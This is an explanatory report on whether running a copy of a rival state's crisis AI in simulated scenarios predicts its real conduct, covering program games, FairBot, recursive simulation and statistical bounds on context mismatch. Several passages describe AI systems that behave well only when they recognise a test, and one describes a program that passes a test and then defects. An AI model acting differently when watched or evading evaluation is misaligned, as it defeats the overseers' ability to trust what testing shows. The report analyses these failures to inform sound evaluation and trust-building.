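# Predicting a Rival AI's Real Choices from Simulated Situations

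## What running a copy of a rival's AI can show

An AI system is software, so anyone who has a copy can run it in a simulated situation and see what it does. Game theorists have begun to study what happens when one party to a dispute can do this with the other party's AI, and some writers on AI and conflict think rivals could use such access to decide how far to trust each other. This depends on inferring that an AI that cooperated in the simulated situation will also cooperate in the real one. Game theorists usually assume this in their models, but a government would have to justify it.

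Suppose state B has an AI for managing military crises and lets its rival, state A, run a copy. A's analysts write a scenario in which two patrol ships collide in a disputed strait and each government must choose whether to put its missile forces on alert. They run the AI on this scenario 300 times, and every time it leaves B's missiles off alert. A would like to conclude that it could safely leave its own missiles off alert after a real collision.

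The case is invented, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems and that the safety frameworks needed to manage the consequences are not yet in place. The United States is modernizing its nuclear command, control and communications, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects that AI could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. Using AI in this way is still some distance from having it choose the response.

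### The crisis as a matrix game

Game theorists would start by reducing the collision to a table. A matrix game (called a "normal-form game" in textbooks) consists of a list of players, a finite list of actions for each, and a payoff for each player in every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player values that outcome. The best-known matrix game is the prisoner's dilemma. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), a research agenda for the game theory of advanced AI, gives it the payoffs below. This report adds the military labels. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

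| | B holds back (cooperates) | B escalates (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back (cooperates)** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A escalates (defects)** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by escalating. If B escalates, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by escalating. So A does better by escalating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both escalate and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

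Mutual escalation is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either side gains a point by switching to escalation. A player can also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance of holding back.

The usual way out of the dilemma is repetition, because players who will meet again risk losing future cooperation if they betray each other now. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this fails here: "A nuclear war is fought only once." They turn instead to remedies that suit software, including programs that run the opponent's program and respond to what it does. Knowing B's choice in advance would not be enough in this table, because A does better by escalating even if B cooperates. The knowledge helps if A actually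 prefers restraint when B is restrained, or if B's AI also makes its restraint depend on A's.

Running an AI shows what action its code produces on one input, while a proof about the code establishes a property, such as "this program cooperates with any program that cooperates with it", for every input the proof covers. Running may be the more natural method for neural networks. In a comment under *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AI systems might bind themselves, a reader imagines two networks of roughly human intelligence with access to each other's code. Neither can detect an intention to kill by inspecting the other's network, but each can construct a scenario that offers the other a chance to betray and run the other in it.

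### What the 300 runs measure

B's AI can be written as a rule, π(*a* | *c*), which gives the probability that it takes action *a* in decision context *c*. The context is everything the AI's choice depends on apart from the AI itself: its instructions, its memory, its information, the options, the stakes and the other side's conduct. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) similarly treats an AI's bargaining procedure as a program whose inputs are information about the other side's program and other features of the strategic situation.

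The rule has to give probabilities because an AI may randomise. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) observes that an AI's code determines its behaviour, so others can sometimes predict it reliably, but drops earlier work's assumption that the simulator can predict the exact action. A single run of a randomising AI shows only one draw, so A needs many runs to estimate the probabilities.

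A's 300 draws from π are informative about the simulated context. If the AI had a 1 per cent chance of escalating there, 300 runs without an escalation would happen only about one time in twenty (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05). A can therefore be fairly confident that the chance is below 1 per cent, and more runs without an escalation would lower that limit.

But A needs the value of π at the real context, which the arithmetic does not cover. An AI that never escalates in the simulated context but escalates half the time in the real one would have produced the same record as an AI that never escalates anywhere, even over three million runs of the same scenario. The difference between the situations A simulated and the one that arises is called a context mismatch, and running the same scenario more often does not reduce it.

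A matrix game has no gap between the simulated situation and the real one, because the payoff table is the whole situation. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) define a strategy as a single probability distribution over actions, so it can't vary with context. They consider a player who can give up some payoff to simulate its opponent, and they stipulate that the simulator then learns what the opponent will do "in the actual game". That assumption is reasonable in their model, and their theorems depend on it, but A has to show that the copy's choice in simulation matches the rival's real choice.

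### What carry-over requires

Carry-over means that the AI does in the real situation what it did in the simulated one. A can justifiably expect carry-over, and expect B's conduct to follow from it, only if four premises hold.

The AI that B deploys has to be the same AI that A ran. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) lists as a premise that one can faithfully simulate an agent by running a copy of its underlying computation. When A and B are states, checking this requires inspection, because B could hand over a gentler version, or hand over the real one and retrain its own copy the following month. To rule that out, A would need to know which computation is running in B's command centre on the day of the crisis, but B has good military reasons to keep A's inspectors out.

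The real context must also match the simulated one in the respects that affect the AI's choice. The simulation's fidelity is how closely the two match in those respects. The contexts don't have to be identical. For example, the name of the strait may make no difference, but the number of minutes left for a decision may make a large one. A does not know beforehand which respects matter. This depends on π, so A can find out only by running the AI in many contexts and seeing where its choices change.

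The AI must also interpret the simulated and real contexts the same way. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* assumes that the agent cannot distinguish a sufficiently well-made simulation from reality. Kovařík and colleagues make a slightly weaker assumption, that the AI either does not learn that someone has simulated it or cannot react to that fact. This premise is strictly a special case of the one about matching contexts, because a clue that the strait is fictional is part of the information the AI has. It deserves separate treatment because A's analysts could get every ship, treaty and missile right and still produce something that looks like a test.

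Finally, the AI's choice has to be the one that takes effect. Much of the current concern about AI in nuclear crises is about systems that influence what people decide. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing AI could help start a war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding decision-makers with information. If B's AI only advises, A's runs show what advice B's president would receive but not what the president would do with it, because A has a copy only of the AI.

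All four premises must hold, so moderate doubts about each add up. If A were 90 per cent sure of each and treated them as independent, it would be only about 66 per cent sure that all four held. They are probably not independent, because a government willing to hand over a doctored copy might also train its AI to behave well whenever it recognises a test.

### Why states would want such evidence

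Evidence this fragile is attractive because states have little else to go on. The political scientist James Fearon gives the standard account of this difficulty in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He observes that because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In one of his examples, two states are dividing $100, and war would cost each of them $20. If both put their chances of winning at one half, war is worth $30 to each ($50 less the cost), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational states still fail to agree on such a split.

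One is private information combined with reasons to misrepresent it. If each state in the example is certain that it would win, each values war at $80 and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Sharing what they know would bring their estimates closer, but a state that wants a good bargain has a motive to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight. Fearon asks why German leaders in July 1914 did not simply ask Russia and Britain what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister did warn the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning changed little, because the Germans knew that Russia had a motive to say this whether or not it was true; three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". More generally, in Fearon's model,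 if A would grab less after hearing a tough announcement and B loses nothing by making one, B makes it whatever its real intentions, so A learns nothing from it.

States can make their signals believable by making them costly, for instance by mobilising troops, but the signals that persuade tend to be the ones that carry a real risk of war. Running a copy of B's AI seems to avoid this problem. It costs little and alarms nobody, and B's diplomats do not write the answer.

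B still has a motive to misrepresent itself, but it would now do so through its choice of which copy to hand over. B may also have reasons not to hand over any copy. In Fearon's model, if A knows exactly how much B will tolerate, it takes that much, which avoids war but leaves B with the worst outcome it would accept without fighting. A copy of an AI that reliably backs down would show A that A could have the strait. Disclosure can also give away military plans, as in Fearon's example of Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure that they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, partly because explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

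Fearon's other cause of war is the commitment problem. A bargain may be good for both sides and still collapse because one of them would later gain by breaking it. He illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them. Repetition doesn't help, because whoever is shot can't respond in a later round.

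Between states, the same trap appears when striking first brings a large enough advantage. Let the prize be worth 1, let *p*<sub>f</sub> and *p*<sub>s</sub> be A's chances of winning if A or B attacks first, respectively, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be each side's costs of war. If *p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, no peaceful division leaves both sides without a reason to attack. With chances of 0.8 and 0.3 and costs of 0.2 each, A needs at least 0.6 of the prize to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 0.5, which add up to more than the whole prize. Fearon doubts that this extreme case has often caused wars by itself. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable bargains and so make other disputes worse.

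B's government can promise to act a certain way later, but running a copy of B's AI would show how the system that will act behaves. The run could therefore stand in for a binding promise as long as B keeps that AI in place.

Several authors have suggested that AI could ease both of Fearon's problems. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) mentions mechanisms that reward truthful disclosure and languages for writing commitment contracts, possibly for use in nuclear disarmament. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton extend research on mutually transparent programs, which had focused on commitment and neglected private information, to cover both. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that an AI could credibly commit to erasing secrets after seeing them, but warns that the same ability to commit would also help with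 extortion and brinkmanship. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to trample them. It finds that a fully credible commitment is hard to achieve when rivals are sure of the threat, but suggests that partial reassurance might be enough to keep rivals who are unsure of it from starting a preventive war.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton makes the proposal closest to A's experiment. AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level could copy themselves and let their rivals inspect the copies until the rivals were satisfied. To protect secrets like Japan's, the copies could inspect one another and report only what a bargain requires. Clifton also gives reasons why this might fail. Building transparent systems could take longer than a state in a race thinks it has, and AI may become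 able to start destructive conflicts before it can scrutinise a rival. Computation may also be a limit, because a side's willingness to fight could depend on too many factors to summarise. A rival could then discover it only by running computationally demanding simulations of what that side would do in one hypothetical scenario after another.

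## Why simulation can secure cooperation in a matrix game

In a matrix game, the payoff table describes the whole situation, so the players do not have to search through hypothetical scenarios. They only need to find out what the other side's program will do. Game theorists have shown that simulation can then make cooperation stable, even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

Researchers usually study this in a program game, where each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read or run the other before it chooses. The payoffs are still those of the underlying matrix game, which here is the prisoner's dilemma from the strait example. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both escalate. If only one escalates, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

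The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the opponent's program defects. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls this solution fragile and unlikely to occur in practice. An extra space in one program would make both defect, so the programmers would have to agree on every character beforehand.

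A simulation-based program avoids this by running the other program and responding to what it does. The obvious version simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and then makes the same move. Its opponent therefore gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. But if both players submit this program, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on, so neither ever chooses a move.

### A program that copies a simulated move

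Oesterheld's remedy adds one line. The resulting program, the ε-grounded FairBot, follows two instructions:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with this program as its opponent, and copy the action it returns.

Suppose A and B both submit this program with ε set at 5 per cent. A's program has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it starts a copy of B's program, which has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating at once and otherwise starts a copy of A's, and so on. The chance that the chain is still running after 100 steps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. On average the chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations, which is 19 here.

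The last copy in the chain cooperates. The program simulating it repeats that choice, and so does every program above it, up to the real one. Both real programs therefore cooperate with certainty, however small ε is, because a smaller ε only makes the chain longer.

It remains to check that B can't gain by submitting something else. Let *q* be the probability that B's program cooperates when it faces A's FairBot. A's program then cooperates with probability *r* = ε + (1 − ε)*q*. With this payoff table, B's expected payoff comes to 1 − *q* + 3*r*, because B gives up one point when it cooperates and gains three when A does. Substituting for *r* gives

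1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

B's expected payoff rises with *q* as long as ε is below 2/3, so B does best to cooperate every time. With ε at 5 per cent, a program that always defects earns 1.15, while one that always cooperates earns 3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit for this table.

The calculation uses *q* for both the chance that B's real program cooperates and the chance that the copy inside A's simulation does. It can do so because both receive the same input, the code of A's FairBot. So the rules of the program game guarantee carry-over from the simulation to the real choice, and B can't gain by behaving well in the simulation and badly outside it.

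Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The line with ε serves as the first round, and each simulation provides a "last round" to copy. The method can therefore work in situations that happen only once, such as a single war, where ordinary repetition can't.

The FairBot can also cooperate with a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Oesterheld shows that the two programs cooperate with each other, although neither was written with the other in mind. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, argue that proofs can be more efficient than simulation, because a well-chosen proof avoids the back-and-forth that a simulation has to play out. However, such proofs may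 be infeasible for large neural networks.

### Three or more players

An interstate crisis often involves more than two governments, and the FairBot is hard to extend to such cases. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider a version that runs both of its opponents and cooperates only if both cooperate. Each of those opponents also runs two programs. With ε at 5 per cent, every program starts 1.9 others on average, so the simulations multiply faster than they end. The chance that the process ever finishes is ε/(1 − ε), or about 5 per cent.

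A program can avoid this by simulating one opponent chosen at random. This works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where defecting punishes everyone at once, so nobody needs to know who defected first. It fails when the punishment has to fall on the right player. In one of the games that Cooper and colleagues construct, player 1 can punish a rival only by taking 3 points from it and giving them to the other rival. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell which rival to punish, because player 2 may have defected first or may have been responding to a defection by player 3 in a deeper simulation.

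The solution is to give every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program finds the first number smaller than ε, and that number's position determines how many rounds of simulation to run. Before running the other programs, it removes numbers from the front of the list, so the simulated programs start closer to the number that ends the simulation. The simulations all stop together because they read the same list. This lets a program simulate every opponent, and itself, at several earlier rounds. It should store each result, since otherwise it would repeat the same simulations so often that its expected running time would be infinite.

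With the shared list, Cooper and colleagues prove what game theorists call a folk theorem. If the players could reach an outcome together, and it gives each player more than that player could secure while the others tried to punish it, then some set of these programs produces that outcome in equilibrium, provided ε is small enough.

Cooper and colleagues show that the theorem fails without a shared list of random numbers. In their example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces to divide. An equal split gives each pirate 10, but a pirate whose program defects three times out of four can expect more than 10 however the other two respond. The other two notice the defection in separate simulations at separate random moments, so they often fail to act on it together. As a result, no program that relies on simulation alone can sustain the equal split under these conditions. Three rival states that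 wanted the full result would therefore need a source of random numbers that all of them trusted.

### When only one side can simulate

In the strait, only A has a copy of the other side's AI. Kovařík and colleagues analyse this one-sided case with a commercial example. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, it takes all $150,000. Alice can trust the AI, walk out, or pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and then trust it only if it cooperates. The payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first, are:

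| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the bottom row, Bobble defects with high probability and Alice, who expects this, walks out. Both get nothing.

Simulation adds a better equilibrium, in which both sides randomise. Let *d* be the probability that Bobble, the AI, defects. Alice's average payoff is 25 − 125*d* if she trusts blindly and 18 − 25*d* if she simulates. If simulating were better, she would always do it and Bobble would never defect, but then blind trust would give her 25 instead of 18. If blind trust were better, she would never simulate and Bobble would always defect, which would make blind trust worse. So the two payoffs must be equal, which happens when *d* is 7/100.

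Similar reasoning shows how often Alice simulates. Bobble gets $25,000 whenever its AI cooperates, and $150,000 when the AI defects and Alice trusts it blindly. Cooperating and defecting have the same expected payoff for Bobble if Alice trusts blindly one time in six, so she simulates with probability 5/6. Alice then expects to gain $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, whereas both get nothing if she walks out.

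Alice can still lose her savings if she skips the simulation and the AI defects, which happens about 1.2 per cent of the time (7/100 times 1/6). Making simulation cheaper reduces this risk by making the AI defect less often. At a cost of $1,000, the AI would defect just 1 per cent of the time, while Alice would still simulate five times in six because that frequency depends only on Bobble's payoffs. The equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks out also remains, so the option to simulate does not ensure that the two sides will benefit.

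Kovařík and colleagues prove that the good result extends to games in which a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. In these games, if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, it creates an equilibrium that both sides prefer to anything they could reach without it. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition, so one-sided simulation helps in the strait only if A prefers restraint when B is restrained.

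The figures also depend on the assumption that a simulation reveals the AI's exact action, including the result of any random draw. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* calls this pure-strategy simulation and distinguishes it from mixed-strategy simulation, which reveals only the AI's probabilities. A's 300 runs resemble mixed-strategy simulation because they only estimate a probability.

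Alice's expected gain from trusting an AI that defects with probability *d* is 25 − 125*d*, which is positive when *d* is below 20 per cent. If a simulation showed her only this probability, Bobble could set it just under 20 per cent and she would still trust it. But her expected gain would then be close to zero, less than the $7,000 she had paid for the simulation, so she would do better not to simulate. Bobble would then go back to defecting, and Alice would walk out as before.

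In some games the ability to simulate harms both sides. Kovařík and colleagues describe two partners who could start a business worth 100 to each. The second partner would keep the profits in an account with a four-letter password. The first partner would not try to steal the money, because there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess leads to prison. But if the first partner can easily simulate the second, the simulation reveals the password. The second partner foresees the theft and turns down the business, so neither earns the 100. A state with military plans to protect might refuse to share its AI for the same reason.

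Simulation can harm the simulator even when it is free. In another game from Kovařík and colleagues, the simulated player has one action that is better for it whatever the simulator does, and the simulator gets a payoff of 2 as a result. Once the simulated player knows that its choice will be seen, it can commit to the other action, and the simulator's best response then yields only 1. The researchers find no simple way to tell, for games in general, whether simulation will help or harm.

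### Simulations inside simulations

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* returns to the prisoner's dilemma, with both AIs in the same position. A single machine holds both AIs' code, simulates their encounter and shows them the result before they choose.

Running just one simulation does not secure cooperation. Only the real AIs see a simulation before they choose, so an AI that has seen one can infer that its choice is real and that its opponent will not see that choice before moving. Defecting gains it a point, so both real AIs defect whatever the simulation showed, and cooperating inside the simulation earns no reward. The paper compares this to a two-round prisoner's dilemma in which only the second round counts.

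The result changes if the AIs in every simulation have a machine too. To stop this from going on forever, the machine has a 1 per cent chance of not running each time, so there are 99 simulations on average. The AIs at the deepest level choose without having seen anything. Those one level up watch them and then choose, and so on up to the real AIs, whose choices are the only ones that affect the payoffs.

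Every level of simulation looks the same from inside, so an AI that has just watched 40 nested simulations cannot tell whether it is the real one or part of a forty-first that other AIs are watching. The paper shows that the probability that it is real equals the machine's chance of refusing, which is 1 per cent.

Suppose that each AI defects if it has seen any defection and cooperates otherwise. An AI considering defection has a 1 per cent chance of being real, in which case defecting gets it 4 points instead of 3. It has a 99 per cent chance of being simulated, in which case the AIs above it see the defection and defect too, and its real counterpart gets 1 point instead of 3. Defecting therefore changes the expected score by 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.97 points, so the AI does better to cooperate. By the same calculation, cooperation holds until the chance of refusal reaches 2/3, which is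 also the limit on the FairBot's ε.

The paper proves that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which later rounds count for progressively less, so the arrangement also has the drawbacks of repeated games. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so are some forms of extortion, such as requiring one side to accept a bad outcome whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. According to the paper, the benefits should prevail in practice, since both sides would have to agree to hand over their AIs and would do so only if they expected to gain.

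Cooperation would collapse if the AIs had even one reliable clue about which level is real, such as a fixed limit on the number of simulations. If everyone knew that the machine never ran more than 100 levels, an AI that had watched 100 would know it was real and would defect. An AI that had watched 99 would then gain nothing by setting a good example for the one above it, so it would defect too, and the same reasoning applies at every lower level.

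### The assumption behind these results

All of these models assume that both sides know the payoff table and that the simulated program receives an input it can't distinguish from the real one.

The players share a table that defines which actions count as cooperation. A FairBot copies the action called "cooperate", which makes sense only if that action means the same thing to both sides. In the strait, A might regard moving missile crews to their stations as escalation, while B regards it as a precaution. Degrees of cooperation are also hard to handle. In *49* (Filan, 2026), the forty-ninth episode of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld says that even in theory it is unclear how severely to punish a program that defects 5 per cent more often than it should.

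The simulated choice is a guide to the real one because of the condition on inputs. In the notation π(*a* | *c*), the FairBot's context *c* is the opponent's code, and the simulation supplies exactly that code. Cooper and colleagues add a list of random numbers to the context. A shortened random list looks like any other random list, so the simulated programs can't determine how many levels of simulation are above them. Alice's AI meets the condition by assumption. We don't need to ask how closely the simulated context resembles the real one in any of these models.

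*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* considers how far this could hold outside a model. Its hypothetical example has two donors, Alice and Bob, who will each give generously to a charity if the other does. Each sends a program to a trusted third party. The program receives a list of the donation amounts from the nested simulations and returns an amount between zero and $100,000. The paper expresses confidence that, barring security flaws, no program could tell whether its answer would determine a real donation, because the list is its only input.

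The paper's next example differs only in that the AIs make the donations themselves, from their owners' online bank accounts. The third party would now have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems and of everything an AI could learn from them. According to the paper, simulation plausibly becomes much harder the more the AI interacts with the world.

A language model can be treated as a program in this sense, and the same paper suggests counting its architecture, weights, initial prompt and sampling settings as parts of that program. A could copy all of these exactly and still have to invent every input the model receives afterwards, such as radar tracks, diplomatic cables and messages from its own commanders. A crisis AI is therefore much more like the AI with a bank account than the program that reads a list of numbers.

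### A test that the program can recognise

The condition on inputs can fail even when the payoff table is fixed and both players are short programs. The essay *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an example, an unsuccessful attempt to improve on FairBot. The attempt was meant to avoid long chains of simulation by testing whether the opponent is "nice". A program is nice if it doesn't exploit an opponent that it predicts will cooperate. A player could then submit a program that cooperates with nice opponents and defects against all others.

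The program tests whether an opponent is nice by running it against CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. If the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, the program cooperates with the opponent. FairBot passes this test after just two calls, because it defects only when its opponent does.

But a hostile program can also pass the test. Before choosing, it runs the program it faces with an empty input in place of an opponent. CooperateBot ignores its input and returns "cooperate", so the hostile program cooperates too. The testing program crashes because it needs a real opponent to examine, and the hostile program then defects. It therefore cooperates during the test but defects in the actual game, where it gets 4 and the testing program gets 0.

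The payoff table, the available actions and the hostile program's code are the same in the test and in the game. Only the opponent differs, but the opponent is part of the decision context, so this is a context mismatch and repeating the test would not expose the program. The essay concludes that patching this trick would not help, since an opponent can always distinguish a naive stand-in from the player it will meet in the game.

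In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld points out that anyone who understands program games is unlikely to submit CooperateBot, a program that cooperates unconditionally. If a program meets CooperateBot in a game among such people, someone is quite likely simulating it to see how it treats easy victims. A program can allow for such tests without being hostile, and its good behaviour towards CooperateBot may show only that it does.

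The essay's second attempt reads the opponent's code instead of running it. It replaces every point where the opponent would simulate the testing program with the answer "cooperate", then checks whether the edited code could still defect. This closes some loopholes, but the edited code can still behave differently from the original. Consider a program that simulates its opponent, copies the result, and defects if the simulation takes more than a second. The edited version passes because it has no slow simulation left to run. In the actual game, the simulation may take too long, and the program then defects even though it is nice in the intended sense. The FairBot can run into the same problem because its long chains may also exceed the limit.

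A's 300 runs are more like this failed test than like the FairBot, which runs B's program against the same program that will act for A. A's analysts can't do that, because a president and advisers will make A's decision, and no copy of them exists to put into the simulation. The analysts have to write a stand-in for their government. If the stand-in keeps A's missiles off alert in every run, the results show how B's AI treats a rival that holds back unconditionally, but A's real government may not always hold back.

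## How far a difference in situation can mislead

A's analysts will make some mistakes in both their stand-in and the rest of the scenario. The simulations can still be useful, because A can accept some chance that B's AI will cooperate in every simulation and then defect in the real crisis. How large a chance depends on what A stands to gain and lose.

### How much error trust can bear

In the savings example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice could gain 25 or lose 100, so trust paid only if the AI's chance of defecting was below 20 per cent. The same reasoning applies to any gain *G* and loss *L*. If the other side defects with probability *d*, trusting it earns (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL* on average, which is positive when

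*d* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist Coleman treats the decision as a bet. A risk-neutral person should trust when the odds that the other side is trustworthy are better than *L*/*G*, which is 4 to 1 for Alice.

The stakes in the strait are far more lopsided. Suppose A, having stayed off alert, would lose a thousand times as much if B escalated as it would gain if the crisis passed quietly. The threshold is then 1/1,001, so A should trust the AI only if it would escalate in fewer than about one such crisis in a thousand.

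Coleman notes that the probability is often the least known of the three quantities. He describes a London merchant banker who lent a Norwegian shipowner £200,000 based on a telephone call. The banker knew exactly how much he could lose and roughly how much future business he might win, but he had to judge whether the owner would repay. A government can't even be sure of the loss. If the loss turned out to be ten thousand times the gain instead of a thousand times, the threshold would fall to 0.01 per cent.

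### Too few runs, or the wrong mix of runs

After 300 runs without a defection, A could be fairly confident that the AI's rate of defection in simulation was below 1 per cent. Carter and Woolson (2004) give the general formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. Medical statisticians use it when no patient in a small trial suffers a particular side effect. After *n* trials without an event, the upper limit on the event's true rate is 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. For 1,000 runs without a defection, the limit is 0.3 per cent. The limit is roughly 3/*n*, so A would need about 3,000 such runs to lower it to 0.1 per cent.

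A can easily run 3,000 simulations in software, but the limit applies only to the mix of situations that A simulated. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses repeated sampling in this way to forecast how often a language model will fail in use. The paper calls its forecast a first-order approximation because it assumes independent runs under fixed conditions and does not model adaptive or adversarial behaviour.

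The computer that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was tested on 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail in fewer than one in a thousand real ones. Such a claim assumes that each kind of emergency is as common in the tests as in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate how far off such a claim can be when that assumption is wrong.

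In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of emergency. If the real mix of emergencies matches the tests, the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But only six of the tests, or 0.2 per cent, come from the rarest class. If that class actually makes up 10.2 per cent of emergencies, the limit is much higher. Passing six tests doesn't rule out a failure rate of 39 per cent within the class, which would make the overall failure rate about 4 per cent, forty times the original limit.

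The remedy requires relatively few extra tests if the engineers know which classes exist. Another 300 tests of the rare class would lower the worst case to about 0.22 per cent, and another 300 of every class would restore the original 0.1 per cent, provided no class's real share exceeded its expected share by more than ten percentage points.

### A bound on the real rate of defection

A more general calculation covers situations that A left out altogether. Let *P*(*c*) be the share of A's simulations that use context *c*, and let *Q*(*c*) be the probability that the real crisis presents that context. Let *d*(*c*) be the AI's probability of defecting in it, which is π(defect | *c*) in the earlier notation. Then

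simulated rate = Σ *P*(*c*) *d*(*c*)

real rate = Σ *Q*(*c*) *d*(*c*)

real rate − simulated rate = Σ [*Q*(*c*) − *P*(*c*)] *d*(*c*).

Since *d*(*c*) lies between 0 and 1, the last sum is largest when the AI always defects in the contexts that are more common in reality than in the simulations, and never defects in the others. The sum then equals the total amount by which *Q* exceeds *P* in those contexts. Statisticians call this amount the total variation distance between the two distributions. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no context in common. Therefore

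real rate ≤ simulated rate + total variation distance.

Suppose that the contexts differ only in how long the AI has to decide, and that A never simulated a ten-minute deadline:

| Time to decide | Share of simulations | Real share, distance 0.10 | Real share, distance 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| One hour | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Ten minutes | 0% | 10% | 30% |

After 1,000 simulated runs without a defection, A can put the simulated defection rate at 0.3 per cent at most. The real rate is then at most 10.3 per cent at a distance of 0.10 and 30.3 per cent at a distance of 0.30. With Alice's stakes, A could trust the AI in the first case but not in the second. If the possible loss were a thousand times the gain, A could not trust it in either case. Even if the AI certainly never defected in the simulated mix, the distance would have to be below 0.001 for A to trust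 it.

The bound can't be improved without knowing more about the AI. An AI that holds back whenever it has an hour or more and escalates whenever it has ten minutes would never escalate in A's simulations, but its real rates of escalation would be 10 and 30 per cent.

Machine-learning researchers use this kind of bound when they train a system on one sort of data and apply it to another, such as a spam filter that moves to a new user. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) gives the bound in the form used here. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) adds a term for cases where the right answer to the same input differs between the two settings. This could happen in the strait. If A's analysts count sending missile crews to their stations as a precaution, but A's government would treat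 it as escalation in a real crisis, the AI could do the same thing in both settings and still defect more often in the real one.

Ben-David and colleagues note that the bound is often too pessimistic, because it allows for errors on any set of inputs, while a real system tends to make errors of limited kinds. This objection is weaker when the AI belongs to a rival. If B knew which scenarios A would run, it could train its AI to behave well in exactly those, much as the hostile program in the earlier example cooperated only when it faced a test.

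The other weakness is that nobody can accurately estimate the distance between arbitrary distributions from a finite number of samples. A's task is even harder because it has no samples of the real crisis. AI developers are better placed because they can draw on past use of their products. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by having it continue a sample of real traffic. The paper traces forecast errors to changes in that traffic and to differences between the simulated and production environments, and finds that the two can partly cancel out. A forecast could therefore be right only because two errors offset each other, and correcting one of them could leave it badly wrong.

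### Contexts that no one simulated

The table described each context only by its deadline. A real context also includes the wording of every cable, the radar tracks and the AI's memory of the past week, and no simulation will reproduce all of these exactly. If two contexts count as the same only when every detail matches, no simulated context is the same as a real one. The distance is then 1, and A can conclude from the bound only that the real rate of defection is at most 100 per cent.

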